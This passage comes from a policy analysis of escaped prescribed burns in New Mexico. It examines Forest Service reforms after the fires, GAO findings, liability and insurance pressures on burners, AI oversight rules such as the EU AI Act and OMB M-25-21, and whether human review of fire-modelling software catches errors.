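| Assumption that would reverse the advice | The crew only has to outpace one side of an escaped fire. For two sides it needs about 46 chains of line an hour, not 22.8 |
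| Observations that trigger recalculation | Smoke fails to drift south-east for 15 minutes; two humidity meters differ by more than 5 points; a tree goes up in flames during the test fire |
| Recorded objection | Firing boss: the debris is too dense for the plan's fuel models. The burn boss must answer in writing before the test fire |

The crew-size error would have been the easiest to find, because anyone who has seen a fire spread knows it has two sides. The humidity line would have forced someone to notice that most of the forecast range was below the limit. To answer the objection properly, the burn boss would have needed a new calculation with fuel model 12, which predicts much faster spread than the models in the plan.

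The smoke and tree triggers would both have gone off during or soon after the test fire. With the sheet, the burn boss could not have declared the test a success until someone had recalculated, and the crew would have had to wait before carrying fire downhill.

Other errors would have been much harder to catch. The date of the fuel data was a reason to inspect the site, but it did not reveal the missing grass. A second humidity meter would have helped only if it was more accurate than the first. The sheet would not have restored radio contact that afternoon, or shown that the backup crews were nearly two hours away unless somebody had included their location. It also would not have helped with the Calf Canyon piles, which needed checks for months after ignition.

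The burn boss could also have read every line and still lit the fire, just as the crew went ahead despite the humidity forecast. Requiring a reply makes an objection harder to ignore, but whether it can stop the burn depends on formal authority.

The sheet would also delay or cancel some burns that would have gone well. If the humidity warning appeared on one burn in five, a burn boss who runs 12 burns a year would see it two or three times a year and almost never see an escape afterwards. Burn bosses could soon start writing stock phrases in reply, much as some wildfire managers learned to adjust WFDSS until its output matched their own views. The trials provide little evidence about this risk because they were so short. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the word experiment about 35.

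Fire managers already use several parts of the sheet. Test fires, go/no-go checklists and technical reviews all give someone a chance to reject a plan, and visiting analysts have questioned strategies on large wildfires. But the fire evidence described earlier comes mainly from inquiries and interviews, which can't show how many bad and good decisions each practice stopped. The measured effects come from studies in other fields, often of online volunteers with little at stake. They are a reasonable guide to which designs to try first, but not to how well those designs would work on a burn.

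An agency could safely test the sheet in the reliance drills described earlier, because technical reviewers see a plan before anyone lights a fire. It could mix sound plans with the flawed ones and add the sheet to half of each. It would count the errors reviewers caught, the sound plans they sent back and the hours they spent. Repeating the test a year later would show whether reviewers were still reading the sheet or just filling it in.

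## Rules on who may stop a burn and who answers for it

A firing boss can object on a form that the debris is too dense, and the burn boss can reply that the crew has allowed for it. Whether the objection stops the burn depends on who has the authority to refuse ignition and what happens to that person if the decision turns out badly.

The rules the Forest Service adopted after the New Mexico fires mostly require the agency administrator and the burn boss to review a burn again closer to ignition. The rules give hardly anyone else the power to stop it.

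### The 2022 pause

In May 2022 Randy Moore, then chief of the Forest Service, ordered a 90-day pause in prescribed burning on every national forest, though Wildfire Today reported that it lasted nearly four months. At its average pace, the agency would have conducted about 1,100 burns in 90 days, and one or two would have escaped. According to Lohmann, Matt Hurteau, a forest management expert in New Mexico, objected that crews could have burned safely in wetter parts of the country. He also feared that onerous new rules for experienced burn bosses would make it harder to protect forests from severe wildfires.

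Moore let burning resume in September on seven conditions. Two concerned publicising the findings and appointing someone to oversee the changes. The other five changed how people approve a burn, and the table compares them with the facts of Las Dispensas.

| Condition | What it might have changed at Las Dispensas |
|---|---|
| Units recheck every existing plan against current conditions | A second reviewer might have noticed the debris or the missing CONTAIN runs |
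| Ignition briefings include the staff who send backup crews | Somebody might have mentioned that the crews were in Taos |
| The administrator authorises each day's ignition separately | The ranger would have decided within a day of the burn, not 13 days before it |
| The burn boss confirms on site that the authorisation still holds; for moderate and complex burns, backup must be within 30 minutes | The burn could not have gone ahead with backup nearly two hours away |
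| An administrator is present for all high-complexity burns and 30 to 40 per cent of moderate ones | Possibly nothing, because the plan rated the burn moderate |

The backup rule is the strongest of these because it depends on a fact that anyone can check. Even so, a crew 30 minutes away would have arrived six minutes too late if called at 16:06, when the burn boss asked for help, because the fire was in the tree crowns by 16:30. To arrive in time, the crew would have had to be called when the first serious spot fire appeared at 14:26.

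Daily authorisation may achieve less than it seems to. Lohmann reported that administrators would sign the day before a burn, but the forecast that put humidity below the limit came out at 08:53 on the day of the burn, so a ranger who had signed the previous evening would not have seen it first. The new form's opening question, whether drought is worsening, improving or stable, may also change little, because the old form asked about drought too, and an official who cited recent snow in reply could do the same again.

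The rule on presence has a bigger gap. Administrators who followed the new rule and chose which moderate burns to attend at random would have been present at about 11 to 14 of the 43 escaped burns, because planners had rated most of the 43 moderate and only two high. According to GAO, headquarters also told staff who asked that an administrator counts as present anywhere in the national forest, even outside the fire's district. Only a high-complexity burn requires the administrator to visit the fire's front line.

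The review of Las Dispensas had proposed two checks that are not among the seven conditions. One was approval from a more senior official on high-risk days. A rule tied to the Energy Release Component, which was unusually high on 6 April, would probably have sent the decision to that official. The official might still have relied on the same faulty crew calculation as everyone else.

The other was recorded agreement from the firing and holding bosses that the test fire had succeeded. This looks more promising because they would give it just after watching the flames, while work is stopped. A firing boss had discussed the debris with the hotshot crew the day before, and would have had to sign or explain why not. Under the 2022 guidance, the burn boss only has to report the result of the test fire to the administrator.

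### What GAO found

By January 2023 the Forest Service had put all seven conditions into effect, but only as interim guidance. It had planned to write the changes into its manual within a year, but in March 2024 it still had no date for doing so. It also had not decided how many of the review's 40 or so further suggestions to adopt.

Officials from all four national forests GAO studied said they had too few qualified managers to sign off every day or be on site. Three of the four regions responded by setting up a virtual "desk" that finds a qualified manager elsewhere in the region. This solves the staffing problem, but a manager who has never seen the site must rely even more on the plan and its modelling. One region also got permission to give backup crews 60 or 90 minutes to arrive at low-risk burns.

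More signatures may also mean less attention to each one. A burn that takes ten days to light used to need one authorisation and now needs ten. At the national rate, an average forest has an escape roughly once in 40 years, so an escape will almost never expose an administrator who signs without reading.

GAO was most critical of how the agency measured results. The Forest Service counts acres treated, and in fiscal year 2023 it beat its target of 4 million. The agency acknowledges in its own documents that counting acres may add to the pressure to burn in conditions that make an escape more likely. One forest had instead adopted the goal of never missing a burn window, a period when conditions are suitable for burning. Its officials said this worked better than the approach many nearby forests took. The goal is an improvement, but it could still make a burn boss who cancels on an apparently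 good day feel like a failure.

GAO examined whether the Forest Service was managing its reforms well. It did not examine whether the reforms had reduced escapes, which was too early to tell. If they cut escapes from about four a year to two, the agency would need at least five years of burning at its old pace to be reasonably sure that the drop wasn't luck.

GAO made four recommendations and closed two of them in April 2025, after the agency wrote an implementation plan with dates and a named contact for each action. The other two were still open at GAO's latest update. In one, GAO asked for a measure of whether fuel treatments reduce wildfire risk, and officials expected to finish it in spring 2026. In the other, GAO asked for a workforce plan. The agency has decided to keep using the same firefighters for wildfires and prescribed burns for at least five more years, but has not planned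 how to divide their time. GAO did not recommend that the agency find out whether its managers stop the right burns.

### Federal practice in 2026

The Forest Service's stricter rules supplement an older national standard, NWCG's *Standards for Prescribed Fire Planning and Implementation* (2022). The current edition dates from May 2022, four months before the reforms, and the U.S. Forest Service desk reference of 2025 still refers administrators to it. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), which cover both the Forest Service and the new Wildland Fire Service, allow agencies to add stricter directions. A condition such as the 30-minute backup rule can therefore apply in a national forest but not in a neighboring park.

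Asking senior officials to be more involved has also been tried before. NWCG listed "more robust agency administrator involvement" among the changes in its previous edition, and the ranger at Las Dispensas twice approved the plan under that edition.

The 2026 interagency standards repeat a sound principle from 2001, that managers should weigh risks against the "cost of either doing or not doing an activity". In practice, every escaped burn leads to a formal review, but a cancelled burn does not.

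In an April 2026 memorandum, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins told the Forest Service to modernise its performance measures for fuel reduction (Lassen News, *Rollins issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum ahead of active fire season*, 2026). Better measures could reduce the pressure to treat as many acres as possible. The memorandum also tells the agency to work with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to "eliminate regulatory barriers for prescribed fire" (quoted in AIHA, 2026). This could weaken safety checks, though the EPA's involvement suggests that Rollins mainly had smoke rules in mind.

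### Lawsuits, insurance and blame

In April 2025 a burn coordinated by Nebraska's Game and Parks Commission escaped and burned more than 8,000 acres of ranchland. The Miller family lost dozens of cattle, and a family member sued the state (Neeley 2026, *NE rancher sues state after prescribed burn kills cattle*). The harm from a cancelled burn is much harder to trace, so nobody is likely to be sued for it.

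Wildfire damage claims are hard to prove even when the fires responsible are known, and someone blaming the damage on a cancelled burn would have to prove much more. In April 2026 an Oregon appeals court overturned a class action verdict against the power company PacifiCorp. The trial judge had let the jury apply the same evidence to every claimant, although the case involved four separate fires, according to McGuireWoods' *Spring 2026 Newsletter Wildfire Regulation and Litigation Across the U.S* (2026).

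*How wildfire litigation became big business in America* (Dickie, 2026) reported that payouts in litigation against utilities had reached billions of dollars. People who light prescribed burns do not make the largest payouts, but they say the prospect of costly lawsuits and rising insurance rates is making their work harder (Dickie, 2026, *Are Multibillion-Dollar Wildfire Payouts Undermining Efforts to Make Forests Less Flammable?*).

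Older reporting gives some idea of what insurance costs. One interviewee in Context's *Insurance woes plague efforts to cut growing wildfire risks* mentioned a premium of $100,000 a year. Ensia reported in 2023 that rates for private forestry companies working with fire had risen tenfold in four years.

For a company that runs 12 burns a year, a $100,000 premium comes to more than $8,000 a burn. If private burns escaped as often as Forest Service burns and each escape cost $2 million, the expected loss would be about $1,700 a burn. The insurer may not be overcharging, because, much like the overseer, it has to allow for a far larger loss and has very few escapes from which to estimate the risk.

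Fear of a lawsuit can lead a burn boss to cancel at a lower risk of escape. In the earlier example, an escape does 100 times as much harm as a successful burn does good. If the burn boss personally suffers a tenth of the harm but gets only a hundredth of the benefit, the harm to the burn boss is 1,000 times the benefit. The threshold for cancelling then falls from a 1 per cent chance of escape to 0.1 per cent, and false vetoes become common. Acreage targets push the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance. Public agencies that are behind schedule feel the most pressure from targets, while the threat of lawsuits weighs most on private burners working near houses.

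Liability probably also affects which advice people follow. In a negligence case, a court considers whether someone took reasonable care. If the software predicted a safe burn and the fire escapes, the burner can show the court that prediction. A burner who lit the fire despite a warning has to justify ignoring it, but cancelling a burn that the software predicted would be safe needs no justification. A burner worried about lawsuits would therefore heed every warning, but might also treat a reassuring prediction as legal protection and go ahead despite private doubts.

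This argument rests on incentives rather than a measured effect. The closest evidence comes from the wildfire managers who feared blame for overriding their decision-support system, and they worried mostly about their careers. Federal employees are in a different legal position from private burners because the government generally answers in court for its employees' negligence at work.

States have tried to reduce the fear of lawsuits. *Fighting Fire with Finance* (Morriss, 2025) describes states adjusting their liability and insurance rules to balance landowners' incentives. The Texas A&M Natural Resources Institute's *Updated prescribed fire liability report for the southern US* (2026) announces a summary of statutes and cases on prescribed fire liability in 13 southern states.

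Since a 2021 law changed California's standard of fault, the state can recover its firefighting costs from a burner who meets certain conditions only in cases of gross negligence, a serious departure from ordinary care (Sierra Booster, 2023). This may matter most after a burn starts to go wrong, because a burner who expects to pay those costs has a reason to delay declaring a wildfire. When crews declared one burn a wildfire, the Meadow Fire, the decision was costly but brought in a large plane that helped keep flames away from homes, according to Mongabay's *As insurers stop covering prescribed burns, states and communities step up* (2023).

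California also set aside $20 million to pay for losses from escaped burns, with up to $2 million for each project, so ten claims at the maximum would empty the fund. The California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *Prescribed Fire Liability Claims Fund Pilot* page says that a qualified burn boss or cultural fire practitioner must lead the burn. In 2025, Washington State passed a law creating a similar fund, which the law's sponsor expected to be running by early 2026 (Public News Service, 2025).

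Protection from lawsuits gives burners more freedom to use their own judgement, but it also reduces the penalty for a careless check. A claims fund could offset this by requiring burners to save the forecast, the software's advice and their reasons for following or rejecting it. Gaps in these records make it hard to study how burners rely on the software, and the requirement would start to fill them at little cost.

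### Legal duties to oversee AI

Burn rules and negligence law apply whether a prediction comes from a conventional model or from AI, but some newer rules apply only to AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system.

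Awareness is a modest aim, since the warning in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses most relevant here. A European fire agency would need to check which date is in force.

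Few fire tools would clearly fall under Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch firefighters or set dispatch priorities, which would probably cover software that divides crews among fires. The list doesn't mention prescribed burning, fuel maps or weather forecasts. A conventional model such as BehavePlus is probably not AI under the Act, because people wrote its equations. Article 14 would not have applied to Las Dispensas if it had happened in Europe, because all the advice there came from conventional tools.

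The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under it, AI counts as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum requirements for these systems, including testing before use, monitoring, operator training and human oversight.

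Whether this covers a fire tool depends on how much the decision relies on the tool. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Software that recommends where to send crews is much closer to the decision than an AI wind forecast, which is a prediction. An agency could argue that the forecast was one of many things the burn boss considered. But a prediction can be a principal basis for a decision even if nobody describes it that way. The burn boss at Las Dispensas chose a unit largely because of a wind forecast.

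### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the employee who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

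Much of the experimental evidence, including Skitka's research on students and the research on pathologists, supports Green's first point, although he was not writing about fire.

One reply is that organisations can supply some of these abilities. Authority is the easiest to supply, and a burn boss already has it. There is time when a plan takes months to write, but not when a fire has just crossed a control line. Training helps with some errors, and reliance drills can show whether these measures have worked.

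This reply is persuasive for errors that a person can check, such as a crew number that leaves out one side of the fire. It is much weaker for a rare failure with no visible sign, because more authority or time doesn't help a burn boss who has no reason to doubt the advice.

Green's own proposal accounts for this difference. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. A fire agency would therefore have to run a reliance drill before adopting a tool. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the agency would have to change the tool, change the review by more than adding another signature, or rely on something else, such as a larger backup crew.

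### What a neighbour can do

The residents who raised concerns before Las Dispensas could not delay ignition themselves, but a resident can in principle ask a court to stop a federal burn. American courts require the resident to have standing, which means showing a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the burn causes and a court order could prevent or remedy. A judge might consider a one-in-1,160 chance of escape too speculative. Smoke would be easier to prove, since it is almost certain to reach someone living downwind.

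The larger obstacle is time. At Las Dispensas, the crew lit the test fire less than three hours after the forecast came out, too soon for a court to hear a neighbour's objection about humidity or wind. Outsiders have a better chance of challenging a burning programme months or years earlier, under environmental law. The injunction over the Mexican spotted owl's habitat, for example, had helped to delay work in the same district.

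Giving neighbours a veto would probably stop too many burns. They would suffer much of the damage if a burn escaped, while the benefits of a successful burn are spread over a region and several decades. Officials have told GAO that public resistance makes burning harder.

It would be more reasonable to give residents a right to a written reply. They could report facts about the site, such as new debris, a road too rough for fire engines or a household without a car, and the administrator would have to respond before authorising ignition. The Forest Service could add this to its standard ignition briefing. Repeated objections would need some limit, because a determined campaign against burning could otherwise keep a small district's staff writing replies all season.
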